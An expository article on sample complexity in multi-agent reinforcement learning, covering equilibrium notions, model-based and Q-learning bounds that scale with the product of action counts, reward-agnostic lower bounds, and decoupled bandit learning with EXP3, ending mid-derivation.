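# The curse of multiple agents: why learning equilibria can cost the product of action counts, and how decoupled learning avoids it

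## Markov games, joint actions and equilibria

A joint action is one action for each player, so the number of joint actions is the product of the players' action counts. Ten players who each pick one of ten actions at the same moment have 100 individual actions between them but 10^10 joint actions, and every further player with ten actions multiplies the number of joint actions by ten. This growth causes trouble in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of how several players can learn to act well by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use it to model board and video games, self-driving cars and groups of robots. The players usually start out knowing little about how the environment responds to them and have to find out by playing, so the amount of play a learning algorithm needs matters a great deal.

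Suppose a game has m players and player i has A_i actions. A method that estimates something separately for every joint action needs data that grows with the product A_1 × ... × A_m. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) calls this the curse of multiple agents. In decoupled learning, each player updates only from its own actions and rewards, and the data needed grows with the sum A_1 + ... + A_m, or even just with the largest A_i. This works only for some kinds of equilibrium and has its own drawbacks.

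### From one round to a Markov game

In a one-shot game, m players each choose an action, all at once, and player i receives a payoff u_i(a) that depends on the whole joint action a = (a_1, ..., a_m). Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, uses the example of two drivers who meet at a junction. Here is a milder version of that game, with payoffs between 0 and 1 (driver 1's payoff comes first):

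| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 |
| Driver 1 stops | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 under the name "stochastic game", is a sequence of such rounds. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies the episodic form, in which each episode lasts H steps and the environment is always in one of S states. At step h all players see the current state s and choose their actions simultaneously. Player i receives a reward r_i(s, a, h) between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a next state s' with probability P(s' | s, a, h). After H steps the episode ends and the next one begins from the same initial state s_1. The players' rewards can be related in any way, so the model covers both cooperation and conflict. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

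The junction becomes a two-state Markov game if each episode lasts two steps (H = 2) and the junction is either open or jammed. Every episode starts with the junction open, and the table above gives the rewards while it is open. If both drivers go, they collide and the junction is jammed at the next step. After any other joint action, it stays open. In the jammed state, both drivers earn 0 whatever they do, and the junction stays jammed.

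A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and step, and it usually assigns a probability to each action. More general policies can also depend on earlier events in the episode and on a random seed that the player draws at the start. A joint policy π collects the policies of all the players. It is a product policy if the players randomize independently. If they share a seed, they can correlate their actions. For example, two drivers who see the same coin flip can arrange that exactly one of them goes, which they could not do by flipping separate coins.

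### The value of a state and of a joint action

The value function V gives the total reward that player i can expect from step h until the end of the episode, if the state is s and everybody follows π:

V_i^π(s, h) = E_π[ r_i(s_h, a_h, h) + ... + r_i(s_H, a_H, H) | s_h = s ]

Here s_t and a_t are the state and the joint action at step t, and E_π averages over the randomness in both the policy and the environment. The action-value function Q is the same expectation with the first joint action held fixed as well:

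Q_i^π(s, a, h) = E_π[ r_i(s_h, a_h, h) + ... + r_i(s_H, a_H, H) | s_h = s, a_h = a ]

For a Markov policy, one can compute both by working backwards from the last step, with V equal to 0 once the episode is over:

Q_i^π(s, a, h) = r_i(s, a, h) + Σ_s' P(s' | s, a, h) · V_i^π(s', h+1)

V_i^π(s, h) = Σ_a π(a | s, h) · Q_i^π(s, a, h)

Suppose each driver flips its own fair coin at every step. At step 2, with the junction open, the four joint actions are equally likely and earn driver 1 a reward of 0, 1, 0.5 or 0.5, so V_1(open, 2) = 0.5. The value in the jammed state is 0. At step 1, driver 1's Q-value is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 if it goes and the other stops, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if it stops, whatever the other does, and 0 if both go. The average of the Q-values for the four joint actions is V_1(open, 1) = 0.875.

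For each player, V is a table of H · S numbers, and Q is a table of H · S · A_1 · ... · A_m numbers. At the junction, V has 4 entries and Q has 16. With ten players, ten actions each, and still only two states and two steps, V still has 4 entries, but Q has 40 billion. Jin and colleagues' algorithm is called V-learning because it estimates V and never Q.

### Three notions of equilibrium

Each player wants a high value for itself, and its best policy depends on what the others do. The usual goal of learning is therefore an equilibrium, a joint policy from which no player gains by deviating alone. Write V_i(π) for player i's value over a whole episode, that is V_i^π(s_1, 1), and π_-i for the policies of everybody except player i. A product policy π is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium if, for every player i,

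max over π_i' of V_i(π_i', π_-i) − V_i(π) ≤ ε

where π_i' ranges over all the policies that player i could follow instead. At ε = 0 the equilibrium is exact.

In the one-shot junction game, two independent fair coins are an exact Nash equilibrium, since going and stopping both earn 0.5 on average against a driver who stops half the time. Using the same coins at both steps of the Markov game is not an exact equilibrium. Going at step 1 is worth (1.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75, because a collision also loses the second step's reward, while stopping is worth 1. A driver who always stops at step 1 raises its value from 0.875 to 1, and no deviation does better, so 0.125 is the smallest ε for which the coins form an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. If both drivers instead stop with probability 2/3 at step 1 and 1/2 at step 2, the equilibrium is exact and worth 1 to each.

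The other two notions let the players correlate their actions. Farina (2024), in *Setting and equilibria*, describes this using a trusted mediator, who draws a joint action from a publicly known distribution and privately recommends to each player its own part, but cannot force anyone to obey. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), which Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed in 1978, a player must decide whether to obey before it sees the recommendation. The condition is the same inequality as for Nash, except that π may be any joint policy, correlated or not, and the deviating player's π_i' cannot use the shared randomness.

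In a correlated equilibrium (CE), which Robert Aumann proposed in 1974, the player sees its recommendation first and can then swap it for something else. A strategy modification φ_i is a rule for such swaps: it turns each recommended action into the action that player i actually takes. If φ_i ⋄ π denotes the joint policy π after player i's swaps, then π is an ε-approximate CE if, for every player i,

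max over φ_i of V_i(φ_i ⋄ π) − V_i(π) ≤ ε

Papers differ slightly on what a swap may depend on. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, let it depend on the state, the step and the recommended action. Jin and colleagues also let it depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode, as do Song, Mei and Bai (2022) in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*. Allowing more deviations makes the equilibrium stricter. The difference disappears if the mediator draws fresh randomness at every step, but it can matter if one seed governs the whole episode, because earlier steps may then reveal information about later ones.

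In the one-shot junction game, a traffic light that picks (go, stop) or (stop, go) with probability 1/2 each gives a CE that is not a Nash equilibrium. A driver with a green light knows that the other has red, so going earns 1 and stopping would earn 0.5. A driver with a red light earns 0.5 by stopping and would earn 0 by going. Neither driver gains from any swap, so the distribution is a CE. A Nash equilibrium must also be a product distribution, and this one is not. Each driver goes half the time, so independent choices would cause a collision in a quarter of rounds, but under the light the drivers never collide. They also earn more with the light, averaging 0.75 each, compared with 0.5 if each flipped a fair coin independently.

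Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, and every CE is a CCE. Jin and colleagues prove both inclusions for Markov games, with the same ε throughout. In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomize independently, so a player's own recommendation carries no information about what the others will do, and seeing it before deviating does not help. Every CE is a CCE because a swap rule can ignore the recommendation. Such a rule amounts to an independent policy of the player's own, which is the kind of deviation that the definition of a CCE considers. If no swap rule gains more than ε, then no deviation of this kind does either.

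The second inclusion is also strict. *Other Equilibrium Notions*, by Panageas, Fukuzawa and Stavroulakis, gives an example using rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Let the mediator choose uniformly among the six joint actions that are not ties. Obeying has an average payoff of 0. So does any fixed action, because the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, so the distribution is a CCE. But a player who is told to play paper knows that the opponent has been told to play rock or scissors, with equal probability. Against that mix, paper averages 0 and rock averages 1/2, so the player gains by switching to rock and the distribution is not a CE.

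Researchers settle for the weaker equilibrium notions because, as Song and colleagues note, learning an approximate Nash equilibrium with many players takes exponentially many samples in the worst case.

### Counting samples

Sample complexity is the number of samples an algorithm needs to get its error below a chosen threshold with high probability; Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give a similar definition in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. For games, the algorithm outputs a joint policy, and the error is the most any player could gain by deviating, which must be at most ε. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so values lie between 0 and H, and an error of 0.1 is a much stricter requirement over 100 steps than over two.

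Some papers count episodes and others count transitions. A transition consists of a state, a joint action and the next state, and an episode contains H transitions. Papers in which the players must learn by playing the game from its initial state mostly count episodes. Others assume a simulator, which returns a random next state for any state, joint action and step the learner chooses. The learner then never has to play a full episode, so these papers count transitions.

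The same result can therefore appear with two different powers of H. For two-player zero-sum games, Li and colleagues report the bound of Liu and colleagues both as H^3 · S · A_1 · A_2 / ε² episodes and as H^4 · S · A_1 · A_2 / ε² samples, where a sample is a transition. Comparing a count of episodes with a count of transitions gives an error of a factor of H, which is as large as the difference between the bounds of Jin and colleagues and of Song and colleagues for learning a CE. These formulas also leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the count grows (halving ε, for instance, quadruples it) but don't give an actual number of episodes.

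An upper bound shows that a particular algorithm succeeds on every game of a given size with a certain number of samples, while a lower bound shows that no algorithm can do so with fewer than some number. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound for learners with a simulator. If a learner uses fewer than some constant times H^4 · S · A_max / ε² transitions, where A_max is the largest of the action counts, then there is a game on which it misses the target ε with probability at least 1/4.

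Upper and lower bounds often do not match. For Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, Liu and colleagues compare their upper bound of H^3 · S · A_1 · A_2 / ε² episodes with a lower bound of H^3 · S · (A_1 + A_2) / ε². The bounds differ only in the action counts. With ten actions per player, the product is 100 and the sum is 20; with a hundred actions per player, they are 10,000 and 200. A gap like this can mean that a better algorithm exists, or that the problem is harder than anyone has proved. In this case a better algorithm did exist, at least in its dependence on the action counts. An early version of V-learning, which Liu and colleagues list in the same comparison, already needed only A_1 + A_2, though its bound had three more factors of H. So an upper bound that contains the product does not show that the problem requires it.

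## Why methods that learn about joint actions need so many samples

The most direct way to find an equilibrium of an unknown game is to learn the game and then solve it. The players record what follows each joint action in each state, use these records to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards, and compute an equilibrium of the estimated game. This method is called model-based because the estimates form a model of the game.

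Keeping records by joint action is useful because the records stay valid when other players change their behavior. A given joint action always has the same distribution of outcomes. Suppose instead that driver 1 at the junction records only its own actions and their outcomes. While the other driver mostly stops, going looks excellent. Once the other driver learns to go, the same action leads to collisions, and driver 1's old records are misleading. Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, call this non-stationarity a fundamental challenge of multi-agent learning, since each player's environment keeps changing as the others improve.

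### Nash-VI, step by step

Liu and colleagues designed Optimistic Nash Value Iteration (Nash-VI) for two-player zero-sum Markov games. Player 1 tries to maximize the total reward and player 2 tries to minimize it, so one Q-table describes the values for both players.

Call each combination of a step, a state and a joint action a cell. There are H · S · A_1 · A_2 cells. For each one, Nash-VI stores the number of visits n(s, a, h), the number of times that each next state followed, and two estimates of the cell's value, Q_up and Q_low. These start at H and 0, the highest and lowest totals possible. Every episode then involves four operations:

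1. Estimate the transition probabilities of each visited cell from the observed frequencies: P_est(s' | s, a, h) = n(s, a, h, s') / n(s, a, h).
2. Recompute the two estimates for each visited cell:
   - Q_up(s, a, h) = min{ r(s, a, h) + Σ_s' P_est(s' | s, a, h) · V_up(s', h+1) + bonus, H }
   - Q_low(s, a, h) = max{ r(s, a, h) + Σ_s' P_est(s' | s, a, h) · V_low(s', h+1) − bonus, 0 }
3. Solve a matrix game at each state to get a joint policy π, and set V_up(s, h) and V_low(s, h) to the averages of Q_up and Q_low under π.
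4. Play π for one episode and update the counts.

The second and third operations run backwards through the episode, so the algorithm solves all the matrix games at step h before those at step h − 1.

The bonus compensates for errors in the estimated probabilities. An average of n quantities between 0 and H is typically off by about H/√n, so the bonus is about that size times a constant and a logarithmic factor. With high probability, V_up is then at least what player 1 could earn by responding perfectly to player 2's current policy, and V_low is at most what player 1's current policy earns against a perfect opponent. The gap between them at the initial state therefore bounds how much the two players could gain by deviating. Nash-VI returns the policy from the episode with the smallest gap.

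The bonus also makes the players explore. An untried cell has Q_up = H, which attracts player 1, and Q_low = 0, which attracts player 2. *Incentivize without Bonus* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes this optimism in the face of uncertainty as the de facto approach to exploration in reinforcement learning. The paper's algorithm has no explicit bonus. It favours models of the game in which some player would gain a lot by deviating, and its bound depends on the number of model parameters, d, instead of the number of cells. That helps if a few parameters describe the whole game, but if every cell needs its own parameter, d is at least as large as the number of joint actions.

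In the matrix game at each state, player 1 takes its payoffs from Q_up and player 2 takes its losses from Q_low, so each player is optimistic about its own outcome. Because the two tables differ, the game is no longer zero-sum. Finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete, and researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm exists for PPAD-complete problems. An earlier algorithm, VI-ULCB, had to solve this problem at every state. Nash-VI instead computes a CCE by solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time.

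A CCE is good enough here because the matrix games approach zero-sum games as Q_up and Q_low approach each other. In a zero-sum game, player 1 must earn at least the value of the game under a CCE, since otherwise it would deviate to a strategy that guarantees this value. By the same argument, player 2 loses no more than the value. Each player's own part of the CCE is therefore an equilibrium strategy. The players must coordinate to play the CCE while learning, but afterwards each can follow its own part independently.

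### Where the product comes from

A cell's bonus shrinks only when the players visit that cell. Visits to (rock, paper) don't reduce the bonus for (rock, scissors), even though player 1 plays rock in both.

In the simplest case, with one state and one step, the bonus after n visits to a cell is about 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100 visits. Two players with ten actions each have 100 cells, one for each joint action, and need about 10,000 rounds. With ten such players, there are 10^10 cells and learning takes about 10^12 rounds, or more than 30 years at a thousand rounds per second.

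The general bound follows from a counting argument. In each episode, the gap between V_up and V_low is at most roughly the sum of the bonuses in the H cells that the players pass through. A cell that they visit n times contributes, over all episodes together,

H · (1 + 1/√2 + ... + 1/√n) ≤ 2H · √n

In K episodes there are K · H visits to share among H · S · A_1 · A_2 cells. The sum of the square roots is largest if every cell gets an equal share, and the total is then 2H · √(K · H · H · S · A_1 · A_2). Dividing by K gives the average gap per episode:

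average gap ≤ 2 · √(H^4 · S · A_1 · A_2 / K)

The average gap falls below ε once K is about H^4 · S · A_1 · A_2 / ε². At least one episode must have a gap no larger than the average, and Nash-VI returns the policy from the episode with the smallest gap.

Liu and colleagues remove one factor of H by making the bonus depend on how much the next state's value varies. The total reward in an episode is between 0 and H, so its variance is at most about H². The simpler bonus allows for a variance of H² at every step, or H³ over the episode. With the sharper bonus, Nash-VI needs on the order of H^3 · S · A_1 · A_2 / ε² episodes.

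A second refinement removes a factor of S. The table V_up depends on the same data as P_est, so the usual error bound for an average doesn't directly apply to it. VI-ULCB handled this with a bonus of about H · √(S/n). Nash-VI instead compares V_up with the equilibrium value, which is fixed, and covers the difference with a second bonus of c/H times the expected gap between V_up and V_low at the next step, where c is a constant. Over H steps, this can multiply the error by (1 + c/H)^H, which stays below a constant however long the episode is.

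After these refinements, only the gap between the product and the sum of the action counts remains, at least when ε is small. Refining the bonus further can't close this gap because it doesn't change the number of cells. The full bound also has a second term, H^3 · S² · A_1 · A_2 / ε, which matters when ε is larger than about 1/S.

### Nash Q-learning

One might suspect that the transition table is to blame, since it's much larger than anything the players need in the end. But methods that skip it run into the same problem. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, study an optimistic form of Nash Q-learning, which estimates Q directly. After the players take joint action a in state s at step h and arrive in s', the algorithm updates the cell they have just visited:

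Q_up(s, a, h) ← (1 − α_n) · Q_up(s, a, h) + α_n · [ r(s, a, h) + V_up(s', h+1) + bonus ]

where n is the number of visits to the cell so far and α_n = (H + 1)/(H + n). The update for Q_low is the same with V_low and a minus sign before the bonus. The algorithm then recomputes the CCE at this one state and moves on.

On the first visit α_1 = 1, so the new sample completely replaces the initial value. Later samples count for more than they would in an ordinary average. With H = 10, the hundredth sample gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01. This helps because early samples use values of V_up that are still far too high. But only about the last n/H samples carry much weight, so the bonus has to be about √(H^3/n) instead of H/√n. Putting this bonus into the counting argument above gives H^5 · S · A_1 · A_2 / ε² episodes, the bound that Bai and colleagues prove.

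The table of Q-values has H · S · A_1 · A_2 entries, and each entry still needs its own visits. Later work removed the extra factors of H but not the product. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) lowers the bound for a Q-learning algorithm to H^3 · S · A_1 · A_2 / ε² episodes, the same as for Nash-VI. The algorithm in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) matches this bound and stores only about as many numbers as the table has entries. Nash-VI stores S times as many, because it keeps a count for every possible next state. The product appears with or without a model of the transitions, and all of these algorithms keep a separate estimate for each joint action.

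### More than two players

Liu and colleagues extend Nash-VI to any number of players and any relation between their rewards. Each player gets its own upper and lower Q-tables, and each table has an entry for every joint action. At each state, the algorithm computes an equilibrium of the one-step game given by the players' upper tables. This can be a Nash equilibrium, a CE or a CCE, and the algorithm's output is an approximate equilibrium of the same kind. The bound is the same in all three cases:

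H^4 · S² · A_1 · ... · A_m / ε² episodes

Computing time depends on the type of equilibrium. A correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium can be found by solving a linear program whose size grows with the number of joint actions, while a Nash equilibrium can be much harder to find.

The extra factors of H and S arise because neither refinement of the two-player bonus carries over. The reason is presumably that a general game can have many equilibria with different values, so there is no single fixed value to compare V_up with. Li, Jiao and colleagues report a bound for many players that is linear in S, but it also contains the full product of action counts.

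At the junction, the many-player version starts with Q_up = 2 in every cell for both drivers, since H = 2. The estimate for (go, go) stays at 2 until the drivers try it. Because no entry can be higher than 2, both going is until then an equilibrium of the estimated one-step game, so the algorithm may explore it and make the drivers collide. The junction is then jammed, and the drivers earn 0 whatever they do. The algorithm does not start with this information, so each of the jammed state's four cells at step 2 keeps its upper estimate of 2 until the drivers have tried that joint action. With ten drivers there would be 2^10 = 1,024 such cells.

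### What the problem itself requires

These bounds describe how many samples particular methods need. Learning an equilibrium doesn't always require a number of samples that scales with the product A_1 A_2, at least in two-player zero-sum games, since the number V-learning needs scales with A_1 + A_2.

No algorithm can do better than the sum of the action counts, A_1 + A_2, up to a constant factor. Zhang and colleagues prove this for discounted games, which have no last step, when the learner has a simulator and knows the rewards. In these games, a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is between 0 and 1, and 1/(1 − γ) corresponds roughly to H. Their proof takes a hard problem for a single learner with max(A_1, A_2) actions and adds a second player whose actions have no effect. Finding a Nash equilibrium is then the same as solving the single-player problem,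 which requires about S · max(A_1, A_2) / ((1 − γ)^3 · ε²) transitions. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so the bound with A_1 + A_2 follows.

Zhang and colleagues explain why the usual proof technique fails to raise the lower bound from the sum of the action counts to their product. The technique starts with a base game and constructs many variants, each differing from the base in a single cell. If every variant has a different solution, the learner has to check every cell. But changing one entry of a zero-sum matrix game by a small amount hardly moves its equilibrium. Moving it noticeably may require changing a whole row or column, and there are only A_1 + A_2 rows and columns in total.

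They also cite a result of Fearnley and Savani (2016) about matrix games with k actions per player, where the learner can look up entries of the payoff matrix one at a time. About k · log(k) / ε² look-ups are enough to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, which for large k and fixed ε is far fewer than the k² entries of the matrix. On this basis they conjectured that the number of samples needed grows with the sum of the players' action counts when the learner knows the rewards. An early version of V-learning, which Bai and colleagues published in the same year as the conjecture, confirmed this for games with a fixed horizon.

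### When the reward comes after the data

So far, the learner can use the rewards to decide what to try next, which Zhang and colleagues call the reward-aware case. In the reward-agnostic case, the learner collects all its data before it finds out what the rewards are. This is realistic because a robot may have several tasks in the same surroundings, and designers often adjust a reward function many times before they are happy with the behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that a learned model can often serve new tasks without further interaction with the environment.

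In the reward-agnostic case, the number of samples must grow with the product of the action counts. Liu and colleagues prove this with a simple family of matrix games. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and player 1 receives a random reward of 1 or 0. In the table below, a plus means that the reward is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and a minus means that it is 1 with probability 1/2 − ε.

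| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | + | − | + | + |
| Row 2 | + | − | + | + |
| Row 3 | + | + | + | + |
| Row 4 | + | − | + | + |

One column is bad for player 1, except in one special row. Player 2 will choose the bad column, so player 1 should always choose the special row. The special cell is where this row crosses the bad column (row 3, column 2 in the table). There are A_1 · A_2 games of this kind, one for each position of the special cell.

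To find the special row, the learner has to tell the special cell apart from the minuses in its column. This is like distinguishing two slightly biased coins, and takes on the order of 1/ε² samples from those cells. A learner that sees no rewards while sampling can't tell which column is the bad one, so it loses nothing by fixing in advance how often to sample each cell. If its total is well below A_1 · A_2 / ε², most cells get too few samples. The special cell could be anywhere, so it's probably among them.

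Liu and colleagues make this precise. With N samples in total and the special cell placed at random, the learner picks the wrong row with probability at least

1 − 1/A_1 − √(100 · N · ε² / (A_1 · A_2))

For ten rows and N = A_1 · A_2 / (1000 · ε²), this comes to 1 − 0.1 − 0.32 = 0.58.

A learner who sees the rewards can do much better on the same games. It can first try each column about 1/ε² times, using random rows. The bad column stands out, because player 1 wins less often there. The learner then tries each row about 1/ε² times in that column alone. The total is about (A_1 + A_2)/ε² samples, up to a logarithmic factor. With 100 actions per player and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 20,000 samples instead of a million. (This shortcut relies on knowing what the games look like. V-learning doesn't need such knowledge.)

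To get a bound for Markov games, Liu and colleagues put an independent matrix game of this kind at each combination of S states and H steps, and have the environment move to a random state after every step. The learner must solve each matrix game to an error of about ε/H so that the errors add up to ε over an episode, which takes about H² · A_1 · A_2 / ε² visits to each game. There are S · H games and an episode visits H of them, so the learner needs at least on the order of H² · S · A_1 · A_2 / ε² episodes.

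This argument may depend on the rewards being unknown. The transitions in these games are uninformative, and the only difficulty is estimating noisy rewards from samples that the learner chose blindly. If the learner were given the full reward function after sampling, it could identify the special row immediately, and the number of samples needed might no longer scale with the product of the action counts.

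It doesn't, because Zhang and colleagues prove their lower bound for exactly that case. In their games, each joint action in a main state leads to a waiting state of its own. The game stays there with probability p, paying a reward ι at each step, and otherwise drops into a dead end that pays nothing. The Q-value of the joint action is

Q = γ · ι / (1 − γ · p)

Each variant of the base game has a slightly lower p for a single joint action. With equal rewards everywhere, this change would hardly affect the equilibrium, for the reason given earlier. But the rewards arrive only after the sampling, and they can be chosen to make the equilibrium depend on the altered cell. The chosen rewards reduce ι for the other cells in the same column, so that their Q-values fall slightly below that of the altered cell. Player 2 now prefers this column because its values are the lowest, and player 1's best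 reply is the altered cell's row, so the equilibrium moves to that cell.

To detect the change in p, the learner needs about 1/((1 − γ)^3 · ε²) samples from that cell, and any cell could be the decisive one. The lower bound is therefore on the order of S · A_1 · A_2 / ((1 − γ)^3 · ε²) transitions. With a single player, the product A_1 · 1 and the sum A_1 + 1 are practically the same, so earlier work on single-agent learning did not need to distinguish them.

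In the simplest model-based method, Zhang and colleagues call the simulator equally often for every state and joint action, estimate the transitions from the observed frequencies, and solve the resulting game. The sampling does not depend on the rewards, so the method works equally well whether the learner knows the reward function from the start or receives it later. The number of transitions it needs matches the reward-agnostic lower bound up to logarithmic factors, provided that small changes in the estimated game change the solving routine's output smoothly. For an arbitrary routine, their guarantee for the policies has two more factors of 1/(1 − γ). The method is optimal if the reward function comes later, but uses more samples than necessary if there is one reward function and the learner knows it from the start.

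### VI-Zero: one data set for many rewards

Without a simulator, the players have to reach a state before they can learn about it, and in the reward-agnostic case they have no rewards to guide them there. Liu and colleagues' answer is Optimistic Value Iteration with Zero Reward (VI-Zero). It's close to Nash-VI, but sets all rewards to zero during exploration and keeps only one table:

Q_unc(s, a, h) = min{ Σ_s' P_est(s' | s, a, h) · V_unc(s', h+1) + bonus, H }

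The formula for Q_unc includes only bonuses, not rewards, so Q_unc measures how much uncertainty lies ahead if the players take joint action a in state s. At each state they choose the joint action with the largest Q_unc, and V_unc is that maximum. The two players have no conflict of interest at this stage, so they act as a single explorer with A_1 · A_2 actions and head for the parts of the game they know least about. VI-Zero returns the transition estimates from the episode with the smallest V_unc at the initial state.

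One then plans for each reward function by working backwards through the estimated game and solving a zero-sum matrix game at every state. This needs no new transitions. Liu and colleagues show that, for each of the reward functions, the error of the resulting policies is at most a constant times V_unc at the initial state.

For N reward functions, VI-Zero needs on the order of H^4 · S · A_1 · A_2 · log(N) / ε² episodes. The log(N) factor comes from a standard argument: to keep the whole procedure's failure probability below p, it's enough to keep each task's below p/N, and the number of samples grows only logarithmically as the allowed failure probability shrinks. Zhang and colleagues use the same argument to get log(N) for their simulator method. Going from ten reward functions to a million multiplies log(N) by six. The guarantee assumes that the reward functions are fixed independently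 of the data, so it doesn't cover a reward function chosen to exploit errors in the estimated transitions.

Nash-VI would have to run again for each of the N reward functions, which takes N · H^3 · S · A_1 · A_2 / ε² episodes in total. Ignoring constants and logarithms, VI-Zero needs H times as many episodes as a single run of Nash-VI, because Nash-VI's sharper bonus depends on the variance of a value function, which is undefined until the rewards are known. VI-Zero therefore needs fewer episodes in total when there are more than H reward functions. However, its players may do very badly while they explore, because they don't know the rewards, whereas Nash-VI has a guarantee on the players' performance during learning.

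The many-player version of VI-Zero needs H^4 · S² · A_1 · ... · A_m · log(N) / ε² episodes, the same as the many-player version of Nash-VI apart from the logarithm. After that many episodes, every Nash equilibrium, CE or CCE of the estimated game is an approximate equilibrium of the same kind in the real game.

Whether it is worth collecting data once for all reward functions, with a number of samples that grows with the product of the action counts, depends mostly on the number of players. An alternative is a method whose sample count grows with the sum of the action counts but which must collect new data for each reward function. For two players with 100 actions each, the product is 10,000 and the sum is 200. If we ignore the factors of H and S, collecting the data once therefore takes fewer samples when there are more than about 50 reward functions. For ten players with ten actions each,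 the break-even point is 100 million reward functions.

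## How independent bandit learners reach an equilibrium in a one-shot game

In decoupled learning, players don't keep joint-action records, which would stay valid when the other players change their behaviour. Each player instead runs an algorithm whose guarantee holds however its environment changes, and ignores the cause of the change. In a game without states, this is enough to find a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the number of rounds grows with A_max instead of the product of the action counts.

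### The other players as an environment

Suppose the players repeat a one-shot game for T rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1. In round t the others play a_-i^t. From player i's side, this fixes a loss for each of its own actions b:

l_t(b) = 1 − u_i(b, a_-i^t)

Player i chooses an action b_t before it knows any of these losses, and afterwards sees only l_t(b_t). This is an adversarial bandit problem. The losses may change arbitrarily from round to round and may depend on everything player i did earlier, but not on its choice in the current round. The game satisfies this condition because the players move simultaneously.

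Nobody can guarantee a small total loss in such an environment, since every action might be bad. A player can aim for a small regret, which compares its total loss with that of the best fixed action in hindsight:

R_T = Σ_t l_t(b_t) − min over b of Σ_t l_t(b)

To achieve this, the player has to randomize. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) show in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that a deterministic player can have regret of at least T/2 after T rounds. An adversary can predict the player's choice in each round and give it a loss of 1. The adversary also gives a loss of 0 to action 2 if the player is about to choose action 1, and to action 1 otherwise. The player's total loss is then T, while one of these two actions has a loss of 0 in at least half of the rounds and so a total loss of at most T/2.

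### EXP3, line by line

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire introduced the standard algorithm for this problem, EXP3, in 2002. The player starts with equal probabilities p_1(b) = 1/A_i and with a running total L(b) = 0 for each action. Every round has four operations:

1. Draw an action b_t from p_t, play it, and observe its loss l_t(b_t).
2. Estimate the loss of every action: est_t(b) = l_t(b) / p_t(b) for the action just played, and est_t(b) = 0 for all others.
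3. Add the estimates to the running totals: L(b) ← L(b) + est_t(b).
4. Set the new probabilities: p_{t+1}(b) = exp(−η · L(b)) / Σ_c exp(−η · L(c)).

The learning rate η controls how strongly the player reacts to its estimates. The division by p_t(b) in the second operation, called importance weighting, compensates for the rounds in which the player does not see an action's loss. An action with probability 0.1 is played in one round out of ten on average, so each observed loss is multiplied by ten. The expected estimate is p_t(b) · l_t(b)/p_t(b) = l_t(b), the true loss. This holds in each round separately, even if the losses change completely from one round to the next. Nash-VI averages over repeated visits to a cell, which requires all of them to follow the same distribution.

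At the junction from the earlier examples, a driver who goes has a loss of 1 if the other goes and 0 if the other stops, while stopping always has a loss of 0.5. Let both drivers run EXP3 with η = 0.5, which is far too high in practice but makes the changes visible. Three rounds might go as follows:

| Round | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 1's probability of going next | Driver 2's probability of going next |
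|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goes | goes | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | goes | stops | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 3 | stops | stops | 0.34 | 0.43 |

In round 1, each driver goes with probability 0.5 and has a loss of 1, so it estimates the loss of going as 1/0.5 = 2. The weight of going falls to exp(−0.5 · 2) = 0.37 while the weight of stopping stays at 1, so the probability of going falls to 0.37/1.37 = 0.27. In round 2, driver 1 has a loss of 0, so its loss estimates for the round are all 0 and its probabilities don't change. Driver 2 stops, which it does with probability 0.73, and adds 0.5/0.73 = 0.68 to its total for stopping. This raises its probability of going somewhat. Round 3 has the same effect on both drivers. Neither driver uses the other's action or payoff.

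### Why the bound contains A_i and not the product

The regret bound follows from tracking W_t, the sum of the weights exp(−η · L(b)) at the start of round t. Since e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0,

W_{t+1} / W_t = Σ_c p_t(c) · exp(−η · est_t(c)) ≤ 1 − η · Σ_c p_t(c) · est_t(c) + (η²/2) · Σ_c p_t(c) · est_t(c)²

Initially W_1 = A_i, and at the end W_{T+1} is at least the weight of any single action b. Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds gives

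Σ_t Σ_c p_t(c) · est_t(c) − Σ_t est_t(b) ≤ ln(A_i)/η + (η/2) · Σ_t Σ_c p_t(c) · est_t(c)²

The first sum on the left is the player's actual loss, because p_t cancels for the action it played. The second sum is, on average, the loss from always playing b. So the left side is, on average, the regret against b.

The last term on the right comes from the variance of the estimates. Action c contributes to it only if the player draws c, which happens with probability p_t(c), so its average in one round is

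Σ_c p_t(c) · p_t(c) · l_t(c)² / p_t(c)² = Σ_c l_t(c)² ≤ A_i

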